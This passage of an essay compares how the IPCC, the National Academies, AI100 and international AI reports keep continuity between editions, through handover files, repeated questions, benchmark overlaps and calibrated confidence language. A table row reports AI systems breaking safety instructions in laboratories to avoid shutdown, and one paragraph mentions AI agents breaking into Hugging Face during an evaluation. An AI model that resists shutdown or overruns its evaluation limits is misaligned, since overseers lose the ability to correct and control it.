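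Former staff can also write down what they learned. *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives lessons for the seventh cycle from people who had worked in all the sixth cycle's support units. The paper was useful, but it exists because six people chose to write a journal article, and it came out after the new cycle had begun.

### What the archives leave out

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle left its best public record so far. The physical-science authors alone answered more than 78,000 published review comments. The support unit also published code for many of the figures and deposited the data behind them in the IPCC's data centres. A new author can therefore redraw one of these figures with newer measurements and know that any change comes from the data.

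A new author will find it much harder to learn why a sentence reads as it does. Many of the answers to comments are only a word or two long, such as "noted" or "accepted", and the authors' discussions took place in meetings and emails that the IPCC does not publish. Studies that they read and decided not to cite are not recorded unless a reviewer asked about them. The InterAcademy Council recommended that lead authors document that they had considered the full range of serious views, including those left out of the report, and give a traceable account of how they arrived at their ratings of likelihood. These two proposals would help a successor more than any of the council's others, because they would create a record of rejected evidence and of reasons.

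Even minutes can be hard to agree on. In Lima in October 2025, governments failed for the second time to approve the minutes of an IPCC meeting held in the summer of 2024, according to the IPCC (2026). They disagreed about whether to write that "many" or "most" delegations had held a view. They had approved an earlier set only after all such words were removed. Without them, a later reader cannot tell whether two governments or a hundred supported a position. Some delegations suggested naming the countries behind each position, which would avoid the problem, but the plenary postponed the decision.

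### Parent bodies that outlive their panels

The National Academies keep some continuity through standing boards, each of which oversees a field and has its own members and staff. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board oversaw two studies of automation and American workers, *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* in 2017 and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in 2024. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, co-chaired the committees for both studies.

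The 2017 committee mainly asked for better data on how technology changes work and for a sustained research programme across several disciplines. Seven years later, the second committee in effect renewed the request for data because the problem remained, concluding that the country still needed better measurement of how and when AI affects workers. It also covered productivity and education in more depth and discussed generative AI, which had barely existed in 2017.

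Having the same co-chairs made it easy to pick up where the first report had left off. It also meant that two people who had diagnosed a shortage of data in 2017 were judging whether the shortage persisted. New chairs might have asked whether the missing data would have changed any policy, but they would have had less to go on. Because committees deliberate in private, new chairs would have had to rely on the memories of staff and former members. The board could not have arranged the second study on its own. It happened because Congress ordered it in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021.

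AI100 works in a similar way but does not have to wait for an outside sponsor, because its standing committee, now under Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, keeps the questions and recruits each panel itself. People can also move from the panel to the committee, as Peter Stone did. He chaired the 2016 panel and was chairing the committee when the 2021 panel reported, so that panel could consult someone who had done the same job. But committee members who have never served on a panel know only a panel's drafts and what its members tell them, and after five years even the members' memories are likely to be patchy.

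### Handovers at the safety report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report has already changed its lead writers once. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann led the writing of the 2025 edition, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the next one. Bengio and colleagues list Privitera and Mindermann as advisers to the chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then as consultants to the report team. The new team could therefore consult them during planning, when it most needed to know what had gone badly the first time, but the former leads no longer controlled the text. This is close to the overlap that the InterAcademy Council wanted for the IPCC, and it took little to arrange. Several other writers, including Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on both editions.

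The safety report's staff are more vulnerable. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for the British government and the other five for Mila. If a British government lost interest, as the American government did in the climate reports, the report would lose most of its secretariat.

According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its three drafting and editing staff answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration. This helps candor, because the officials who coordinate the secretariat cannot tell the drafters to soften a finding. However, the first panel did not meet until 19 days after its members' terms began. If the same happens in 2029, the drafters will have no one to report to on substance in the weeks when new members most need a briefing. The members cannot renew the drafters' contracts, but they could ask the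 university now to keep at least two of the three until the end of 2029.

The UN panel's report also names nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the telecommunications agency. Some of them will probably still work in the UN system after all 40 members have left. Unless the panel keeps its own records, new members may have to learn about its early debates from employees of agencies with their own interests in AI policy.

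### When memory gets in the way

There is a good argument for telling new authors less. Psychologists have found that people who start from a given number usually move too little away from it, which they call anchoring. Suppose a panel puts the chance of some harm at 20 per cent, and new evidence then justifies 60 per cent. If each later panel settles halfway between the last published figure and its own estimate, the next three reports will give 40, 50 and 55 per cent. Readers will think the danger is growing with each report, although the evidence changed only once.

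Anchoring is particularly dangerous in AI because the evidence can change a great deal between reports. Returning authors can make it worse. Venturini and colleagues think these authors preserve the IPCC's institutional memory but acknowledge that they may also keep out new ideas. They quote an IPCC author who complained that a small group of regulars, often working with the support unit, "is actually running the show". Newcomers on such a panel are unlikely to overturn a conclusion the regulars wrote.

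This is mostly an argument against passing on conclusions. Knowing how their predecessors searched the literature, or which benchmark turned out to be faulty, doesn't make new authors more likely to accept the old findings. A panel could therefore give its new members the methods, data and list of mistakes on the first day, and ask them for provisional answers to the main questions before they read the last panel's reasoning. Where their answers differed from the last panel's, they would have to explain why. A panel with three months to write a report might manage this for only five or ten main findings, but those are the ones most readers will compare between reports.

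### A handover file

Members should add to the file after every report, while they still remember the arguments. They will be less frank if they expect to see their notes in a newspaper, so the panel could publish the data, the code and the reasons for its wording, and restrict the notes on disputes to the next panel and its staff for a few years. The file should contain:

- for each main finding, the reasons for the final wording, the alternatives that the authors considered, and the kind of evidence that would have changed their minds;
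- the studies that they read and left out, with a reason for each, such as a weak method or company figures that nobody outside could check;
- the disputes that they did not resolve, with each side's case in its own words and the research that might settle the matter;
- the search terms, cut-off dates, spreadsheets and code, plus the exact version of every AI model discussed and saved copies of important test results, since companies withdraw old models and a later panel may be unable to repeat a test;
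- the errors that they found after publication, the ones that reviewers caught just in time, and any complaints that still need an answer;
- what happened to the last panel's recommendations and to its own promises of future work;
- the names of two or three former members who have agreed to answer questions for the first six months, and of the person who can approve a correction when no panel is sitting.

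## Choosing questions and measures that can be repeated

A handover file is most useful if the new panel answers the same questions as the old one. Panels seldom choose these questions. Governments approve the outlines of IPCC reports, sponsors negotiate the National Academies' statements of task, and AI100's standing committee writes the charge for each study panel. Any of them can leave out a subject they would rather avoid, and readers are unlikely to notice because a report that answers all its assigned questions looks complete.

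### Who chooses the questions

Governments can first influence an IPCC report during scoping. Authors must keep the chapter titles that the plenary approves but can treat the topics listed under each one as indicative. A government that gets a topic struck from the list therefore makes it less prominent but doesn't ban it. Getting a whole chapter struck does more damage.

At the IPCC's Hangzhou plenary in February 2025, governments agreed on outlines for the seventh cycle's three main reports. They could not agree on the outline of a separate report on how countries should count carbon removal, partly because some delegations did not want it to cover removing carbon dioxide from oceans, lakes and rivers. Those delegations may have had a legitimate reason, since scientists still find it hard to measure how much carbon these methods remove. The IPCC publishes both the experts' proposed outline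 and the version governments approve, so anyone can check what changed.

The sponsor of a National Academies study can simply stop paying for it. In August 2017 the US Interior Department told an Academies committee to halt a study, already under way, of the health of people living near surface coal mines in Appalachia. The Academies can do a study without a sponsor by using their own money. In 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. No agency had asked for a review of the evidence, so the Academies paid for one and published it that September, before the public comment period closed. They cannot do this often because most of their studies depend on outside funding.

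Sponsors can also make reports easier to compare by asking every committee the same narrow question. When Congress ordered the reviews of Agent Orange, it required each committee to assess whether the evidence showed a statistical association between exposure to the herbicides and each disease. Committees sorted the diseases into four categories of evidence. Successive committees moved high blood pressure from "inadequate or insufficient" evidence to "limited or suggestive" and then, in 2018, to "sufficient". A veteran could follow the change without reading the rest of the reports. The committees did not have to settle whether the herbicides had caused a disease, although many veterans presumably wanted to know.

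### AI100's twelve questions

AI100's first report was hard to repeat. The 2016 panel covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care, education and public safety, and looked ahead to 2030. For the second report, the standing committee wanted a format that later panels could reuse. According to AI100, Horvitz's reason was that it takes at least two points to define a line. The committee suggested twelve standing questions that future panels might also answer, and asked the 2021 panel to annotate the 2016 report to show what had and had not changed.

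AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) lists the questions. They ask for:

- pictures that reflect progress in AI
- the most important advances
- the most inspiring open challenges
- progress in understanding human intelligence
- the prospects for more general AI
- how public sentiment has changed
- what governments should do
- how universities and companies should divide the work
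- the most promising opportunities
- the most pressing dangers
- the effects on socioeconomic relationships
- whether "building in how we think" is a good long-term approach to designing AI

The 2026 edition also has twelve standing questions, which Stanford HAI describes as the same ones. Reusing the questions began as a suggestion in 2019 and is now AI100's practice.

One of the repeated questions is "How has AI impacted socioeconomic relationships?" The 2021 panel answered that AI had not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole, perhaps because its use was still confined to narrow parts of it. According to Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026), the 2026 panel found that AI's economic impact did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. "AI is not yet ..." the panel wrote. In the five years between the reports, investment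 in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier investment booms, but the two panels gave much the same answer about the wider economy. That similarity would have been easy to miss if each panel had chosen its own angle on the subject.

Other answers are harder to compare. Under "What are the most pressing dangers of AI?", the 2021 panel discussed excessive faith in technical solutions, statistical approaches to justice, disinformation, and discrimination and risk in medicine. Smith's list of the 2026 panel's main takeaways includes cyberattacks, the lost reliability of photographs and recordings as evidence, and risks that people once dismissed as science fiction. Because the question was open, the second panel could report unexpected dangers even though it was asked the same thing. But a reader cannot tell from a list of "the most pressing" dangers whether one missing from the new list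 has shrunk or been overtaken by others. The committee could fix this by asking each panel to comment on every item in the previous answer before adding its own.

The question about open challenges would benefit from the same rule. The 2021 examples included the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in 2025. A panel that only wrote a new list of challenges would leave out this progress, which is one of the most informative facts about the old list.

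A few questions may stop being useful. The one about "building in how we think" comes from an argument among researchers over whether to give machines human knowledge of a problem or to rely on general methods and more computing power. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, said in hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026) that researchers used to think more intelligent machines would need new scientific insights, and then found that they only had to scale up existing ideas. If the next panel agrees, the committee may want to retire the question. It should then publish a final answer and explain why it is dropping the question, so that nobody mistakes the gap for an oversight.

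Rahwan also said that the 2021 report was very positive about AI's potential for rapid progress but missed the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream technology. None of the twelve questions covers how many people use AI, or for what. Including such a question in 2021 would have given the 2026 panel a baseline, though it would not have improved the 2021 forecast. The AI Index collects usage figures every year, and a standing question could require each panel to interpret them.

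### Extra questions

Each edition can also cover subjects that change from one report to the next. In 2021 the panel answered two additional questions, based on workshops that the standing committee had picked from more than 100 proposals. One was about using AI to make predictions in areas such as criminal justice and social services, and the other was about using AI to care for people. In 2026 the panel wrote two "deep dives" alongside the standing questions.

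A fixed core with a few changing extras is a sensible compromise that an annual body could copy, but it has two weaknesses. The committee chose the 2021 extras early, and the workshops took place in 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first showed many people what scaling could do. An extra question also gets only one answer unless a later committee asks it again. The question about care looks like a good candidate for the standing list. The 2021 panel concluded in AI100's *Workshop Questions and Responses* (2021) that AI should support caring relationships and not replace them. Five years later, Rahwan named romantic relationships with chatbots among the effects that researchers need to study.

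The easiest safeguard against a committee's blind spots would be a thirteenth standing question about what important subject the other twelve leave out. Members who thought the committee had avoided a subject could then say so in the report.

The UN panel has no standing questions yet. Its mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which is too broad to make two reports comparable. The members could choose five or six questions for the 2027 report and keep them until their terms end. They would have to leave most of each report free for other topics, since a yearly report on AI will always need to cover something nobody foresaw.

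Each AI100 panel has different members, so even if the questions are identical, a different answer may reflect different people. A survey can avoid some of this problem by returning to the same group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, people with a strong forecasting record and members of the public. Its eighth round repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 from its first round, in the summer of 2025. An assessment body could run a small survey like this among its former members, who would need perhaps an hour a year to answer it.

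### When a body narrows its scope

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited the second question to what they called "emerging" risks. The 2025 edition had a section on each of 13 risks, and the 2026 edition covers eight. Readers can follow seven of the 13 from the first edition to the second: harmful fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs. The eighth risk in the 2026 edition, the risk to human autonomy, is new.

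The safety report dropped its sections on six risks: bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and the concentration of the market in a few companies. AI companies face lawsuits or local opposition over several of these. There is no sign that any company asked for the change, and the stated reasons are reasonable, since a narrower report can go deeper and the UN panel has a wider remit. But the plan depends on the UN panel covering the rest, and Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's first report also favoured frontier AI over everyday harms. If both bodies concentrate on the frontier, neither will track the subjects that the safety report dropped.

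Governments decided in advance to limit the UN panel to non-military AI. This boundary is awkward because military and non-military AI share much of their technology. The panel could write its brief on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face because the incident happened during a company's evaluation. If an army used the same agents against an enemy's computers, the panel could still describe what such agents can do, but assessing the attack would probably be outside its mandate.

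Both bodies could print a short list of excluded subjects in every edition, stating who excluded each subject, when an assessment body last covered it and where to find more recent work. The list would take up half a page, and a minister reading it would understand that the omission of military AI doesn't mean there is little to worry about.

### Splitting a change into its causes

Even when the question stays the same, the method for answering it will improve. In 2013, the IPCC's fifth report estimated that the world had warmed by 0.78°C between 1850–1900 and 2003–2012. In 2021, the sixth report put the warming up to 2011–2020 at 1.09°C. A reader could easily take the whole 0.31°C difference for new warming, but part of it comes from changes in method.

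The sixth report used newer temperature records, with better coverage of the fast-warming Arctic, where there are few weather stations. Applying these records to the earlier decade as well raised its warming from 0.78°C to about 0.90°C. Of the apparent increase between the two reports, 0.19°C was further warming between the two decades, measured on the new records, and about 0.1°C came from better data and methods. The Summary for Policymakers gave both figures, so readers could see that roughly a third of the apparent increase was not due to further warming.

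The calculation involves measuring the old period again with the new method, then comparing the two periods using that method. Climate scientists could do this because they had kept the old observations. AI researchers often need the old system itself to repeat a measurement, so an AI body that wants to separate real change from the effect of a new method has to plan for it before the company withdraws the model.

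### How long a task an AI system can finish

The closest thing AI has to a temperature record is a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR collects software tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person, from a few seconds to many hours. An AI system then attempts each task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is

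p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and b describes how quickly success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50 per cent, so h is the system's "time horizon". The horizon refers to the human's working time. A system with a horizon of two hours may finish the task in ten minutes.

Choosing a stricter success rate than 50 per cent can greatly shorten an AI's estimated time horizon, the length of task it can complete at that rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In the 2026 safety report, which uses the stricter kind of figure, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes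 a year earlier. If the next edition used the 50 per cent figure without explanation, readers might think that AI had improved tenfold when only the threshold had changed.

The growth rates are easier to reconcile than the lengths. A rise from ten minutes to thirty in a year means doubling every seven and a half months. The starting point was under ten minutes, so the true doubling time was a little shorter, near the slow end of the four to seven months that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites.

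In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, moved to different testing software and remeasured some older models. Its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, although the model was the same. Estimates for earlier models mostly fell. These shifts shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from about 5.4 months to 4.3.

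Because METR measured the old models again, readers can split a change as the IPCC did. Suppose one report had printed GPT-5's original figure and the next the new figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a little over five hours. The horizon would seem to have grown by a factor of about 2.3. The new tests account for a factor of about 1.55 (GPT-5's new figure divided by its old one), and the better model accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5 (Opus 4.5's figure divided by GPT-5's, both on the new tests). More than half of the apparent improvement would have come from the change in method.

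A change in method can also determine whether a forecast is judged correct. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict progress on METR's measure. A forecaster who predicted a three-hour horizon for a certain model could be wrong on one set of tasks and right on the other. A standing question that uses the measure should therefore specify the version and the success rate.

By February 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading systems. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its task collection was almost saturated. Systems released since then are more capable. METR can extend the measure with longer tasks, because hours of human work remain a meaningful unit at any length. But somebody has to write those tasks and estimate how long people need for them, and it is expensive to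 time a task that takes a person two weeks.

### When a test becomes too easy

Saturation is a bigger problem for tests that give a percentage score. Once the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer tell a good system from a much better one. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a single year (The Decoder 2026, reporting on the AI Index). More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's technical progress as outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

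Once models score near the top of a benchmark, some further gains may mean little. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had checked many of the problems that models still failed and found that most of these had faulty tests, which could reject correct solutions. They also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training.

An assessment body that replaces a saturated test with a harder one will see the scores drop, and a careless reader may conclude that AI has got worse. The remedy is to run both tests on the same systems for one cycle. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that each test has 200 problems and that the body gives both of them to three systems in the same year:

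| System | Old test | New test | Odds on old test | Odds on new test | Old odds ÷ new odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 80% | 7% | 4.0 | 0.075 | 53 |
| Middle | 90% | 14% | 9.0 | 0.163 | 55 |
| Best | 96% | 30% | 24.0 | 0.429 | 56 |

The odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a score of 80 per cent gives odds of 4. Odds are more useful here than percentages because they have no ceiling. The last column is about 55 for all three systems, which suggests that the new test is harder by a constant factor.

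A year later, the body runs only the new test, and the best system scores 55 per cent. Its odds are 1.22, and multiplying by the conversion factor of 55 gives about 67 on the old scale, equivalent to a score of 98.5 per cent. The best system's odds have risen from 24 to 67, a factor of 2.8. If the best score on the old test had been 85 per cent the year before the overlap (odds of 5.7), the odds would have risen by a factor of 4.2 in that year. Progress has slowed but is still fast. Without the overlap, a reader would have seen scores of 85, 96 and 55 per cent, with no way to compare the last with the first two.

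The method can fail. If the last column had read 53, 55 and 200, the best system might have seen the old test's answers in training, or the two tests might measure different skills. In either case the body should start a new series and say that it cannot be joined to the old one. Chance also affects the factor more when scores are near 100 per cent. The best system's 96 per cent reflects eight failures out of 200, and with five or eleven failures its factor would have been 91 or 40 instead of 56. This is a reason to include weaker systems and to begin the overlap early, perhaps when the best score passes 80 per cent.

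Scientists who measure sea level from space already work this way. When a new satellite replaces an old one, the two first fly close together over the same ocean for several months, so that researchers can find and remove any constant difference between their instruments. Solar researchers had no such overlap when one instrument that measured the Sun's brightness stopped in 1989 and its successor did not reach orbit until 1991. Two groups bridged the gap with different data and disagreed for years about whether the Sun had become slightly brighter in the meantime.

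## Stating confidence in the same terms each time

Two panels that ask the same question and use the same measure can still confuse readers if one writes "likely" and the next writes "probable". The IPCC addresses this with calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which words such as "likely" stand for stated ranges of probability. It issued similar guidance for its third and fourth reports. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the present rules, which the IPCC kept unchanged for the sixth report.

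### The IPCC's two scales

The likelihood scale describes the chance that something has happened or will happen:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100 per cent. The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and "likely" means only a chance of at least about two in three. Authors should therefore use the most informative term that applies. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy so that authors don't have to argue over whether a chance is 65 or 67 per cent.

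The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and describes how well founded a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Confidence rises with both, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two terms and assign no confidence level.

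A sentence can use both scales. "It is likely that the river will flood more often (medium confidence)" means that the chance is at least 66 per cent and that the basis for this figure is only fairly good. If a sentence contains a likelihood but no confidence level, the reader should assume that confidence is high or very high.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, but that reading was correct until they changed the rules. In the older IPCC glossary, "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten of being right. A Unitarian Universalist Association page, *Well Put that in your Pipe and Smoke It*, still quotes that wording. "High confidence" therefore means different things in the 2007 and 2013 reports. The IPCC published an annex comparing the two systems, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), but few people who quote a summary will open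 it.

Every key finding also needs a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter where the authors describe the evidence and the level of agreement behind the finding. They can explain how they reconciled conflicting studies, what they assumed and which factors mattered most.

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they anchor on earlier values. In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each team member write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts.

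### One estimate in six reports

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Every IPCC report has estimated it, so it works well for comparing editions. The comparison starts in 1979, before the IPCC existed, when a committee of the US National Research Council estimated the warming at 1.5 to 4.5°C.

| IPCC report | Range | Label | Other limits |
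|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | None from a common scale | |
| 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | None from a common scale | |
| 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely | |
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | Likely | Below 1.5°C very unlikely |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely, high confidence | Below 1°C extremely unlikely, above 6°C very unlikely |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Likely, high confidence | 2–5°C very likely |

The early estimates were expert judgements based largely on climate models, according to IPCC (2007). The 2007 report combined models with constraints from observations, raised the lower bound to 2°C and gave a best estimate of about 3°C.

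Six years later the lower bound went back down. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* of 2013 attributes the change to new studies of observed warming, which fitted best with a sensitivity in the lower part of the range. Climate models supported the upper part. The IPCC could not agree on a single best value across the lines of evidence, so it withdrew the best estimate. The range was now the same as in 1979, but the IPCC wrote that confidence was much higher than before because the records were longer and the models better.

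Climate sceptics treated the drop in the IPCC's lower bound for climate sensitivity, from 2 to 1.5°C, as proof that earlier estimates had been overblown, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Revises Climate Sensitivity*. But the IPCC rounds these bounds to the nearest half degree, so this was the smallest change it could have reported.

The 2021 report raised the bound to 2.5°C. A short calculation shows how new evidence had undermined the low estimates of 2013:

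S = F₂ × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

S is the sensitivity and F₂ the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. ΔT is the warming since 1850–1900, ΔF the change in heating over the same period, and ΔN the part of that heating that has not yet warmed the surface, mostly because the oceans are absorbing it. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) used 3.93 watts per square metre for F₂, 2.20 for ΔF, 0.59 for ΔN and 1.03°C for ΔT, which gives 2.5°C. The same method gave 2.0°C at the time of the 2013 report. The result rose mostly because newer temperature records showed more warming, the estimate for F₂ was 8 per cent higher, and scientists now thought that air pollution had offset more of the heating, which makes ΔF smaller.

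A fourth revision changed the method. The oceans have warmed most in places where the planet sheds extra heat easily, such as the western tropical Pacific. Forster and colleagues expect more warming over centuries in places where heat escapes less easily, so past warming understates the long-run response. When they allowed for this poorly known effect, using a mid-range value, the estimate rose from 2.5 to 3.5°C. The lower limit hardly moved, from 1.6 to 1.7°C, but the upper limit rose from 4.8 to 13.8°C, so recorded warming can rule out a low sensitivity but not a high one.

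For the upper end, the authors needed other evidence, from ancient climates, cloud physics and relationships across climate models. They also had *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb, Annan and colleagues, 2020), which statistically combined several of these kinds of evidence. Its likely range was 2.6 to 4.1°C, according to the team's summary on Skeptical Science, a climate website.

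The 2021 chapter is a good example of a traceable account. Forster and colleagues explain that they first settled on a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, then placed each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the same end of the very likely range, which gives 2.5 and 4°C. A later panel can see that 2.5°C came from a rule of thumb and that new evidence on the 2°C limit would change it.

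### What the label adds to the range

People often treat a range as if errors followed a bell curve, on which the 90 per cent range is about 1.72 times as wide as the 66 per cent range. The IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely (66 per cent) range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity. A bell curve would therefore give a 90 per cent range of about 2 to 4.5°C, but the report's is 2 to 5°C. The chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is about 5 per cent in the report, compared with a little over 1 per cent on the bell curve.

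The upper tail is longer because calculating the sensitivity involves dividing by an uncertain number, the heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If this is 1.3 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 3.93 ÷ 1.3, or 3.0°C. If the true value is 0.5 higher, the sensitivity falls by 0.8 degrees to 2.2°C, but if it is 0.5 lower, the sensitivity rises by 1.9 degrees to 4.9°C.

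Forster and colleagues could not rule out values above 5°C, so they gave that limit only medium confidence and the other bounds high confidence. A planner who copies "2.5 to 4°C" into a briefing without the word "likely" leaves out the possibility of higher values, which should worry the planner most. AI measurements can be just as lopsided. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 extended much further above the estimate than below it.

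### What readers understand

A fixed scale only helps if readers know it. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how people interpret the IPCC's scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 people what probability was conveyed by each of a set of sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others read versions with the percentages printed beside the words. People's answers departed from the IPCC's definitions even when they had the table, but were closer to them when the percentages were printed in the sentences.

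Those participants were all in the United States and were tested in English. A larger study, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), involved more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers nearly everywhere interpreted the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing a numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the IPCC's meaning and made interpretations more consistent across languages.

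These were members of the public, and an official who regularly reads IPCC summaries may do better. Still, a minister or a journalist may see only one or two such sentences a year. The remedy is to print the range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", which adds only a few characters. The number also protects the term's meaning in translation, which matters for a UN panel whose findings circulate in six official languages and many others.

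Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, so "unlikely" may suggest different chances for a rainy weekend and for a catastrophe. Numbers do not solve every problem either. People react more strongly to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and the guidance advises authors to consider giving both.

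### How evenly authors apply the scales

The IPCC's three working groups have not used the scales in the same way. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the fifth report, noted that likelihood terms did not appear very often in the volume on impacts, which relied more on terms for evidence, agreement and confidence. It described the combination of scales as confusing.

In *Unleashing Expert Judgment in Assessment* (2017), Mach and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the guidance, studied how the fifth report's teams had applied it. They found differences between the working groups and recommended a simpler sequence, in which authors always start with evidence and agreement and move to confidence and then likelihood only if they can justify it. They also explained confidence more clearly, as a measure of how well scientists understand the subject.

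Janzwood's *Confident, Likely, or Both?* (2020) examined the special reports the IPCC published early in its sixth cycle and found that authors used the confidence scale much more than the likelihood scale and did not all combine the two in the same way. The guidance on using these scales was almost ten years old by then. Keeping it fixed helped readers compare the fifth and sixth reports, but it also preserved the parts authors found hard to apply.

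One of these parts is the word "agreement". The four-page note never specifies whose agreement counts. A team might mean that most published studies point the same way, or that most of its own members accept the finding. In a young field with few studies, these can differ widely.

Confidence is also harder to state for some subjects than for others. Authors who assess temperature have long measurements and physical theory, so they can often calculate a probability. Those who assess whether a carbon tax works have only a few cases, each in a country with different politics. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, discusses how hard it is to apply the framework to such policies. Much of the evidence on AI's social effects resembles the evidence on carbon taxes.

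### Vocabulary in the AI reports

Neither of the two international AI bodies has adopted a scale like the IPCC's. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues use ordinary words such as "plausible", "could" and "may", and set out gaps in the evidence alongside their findings. They are frank about uncertainty, but their wording is hard to compare from one edition to the next.

The executive summary of the first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "may" in several senses. The statement that AI-assisted screening "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some research settings expresses doubt about a past measurement. The statement that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" expresses uncertainty about the future. This second "may" is compatible with almost any of the seven terms on the IPCC's likelihood scale.

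Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to use calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty, so that readers could see how strong the evidence for each position was. They linked this request to a complaint that the members had smoothed over their disagreements. Where members disagreed, Tucker and colleagues wanted the report to present each view and the basis for it.

Some of the panel's findings would be easy to label. Under the 2010 guidance, they might come out like this:

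| The panel's finding, in brief | Treatment under the IPCC's guidance |
|---|---|
| In laboratories, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down | A plain statement of fact, if the evidence is overwhelming |
| The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can do doubles every four to seven months | A likelihood for the range if the data allow it, otherwise a confidence level |
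| If this continues, agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks | Separate labels for the trend continuing and for the result if it does |
| The gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe | Terms for evidence and agreement, no probability, and an account of what the outcome depends on |

Authors are most likely to get the third row wrong. A conditional finding can be nearly certain even when its condition is doubtful. "If the trend continues" may be a modest assumption over six months but a bold one over five years. Without a label for the condition, readers will tend to remember only the result.

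The last row would also require authors to decide whether the finding belongs in the summary. The IPCC asks authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and to explain carefully why they include them. Catastrophic risk from AI would clearly be such an area, and the explanation would address another of Tucker and colleagues' complaints, that the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities.

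### Scenarios and forecasts

Much of what governments want to know about AI has not happened yet, so it cannot be measured. For the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues used scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

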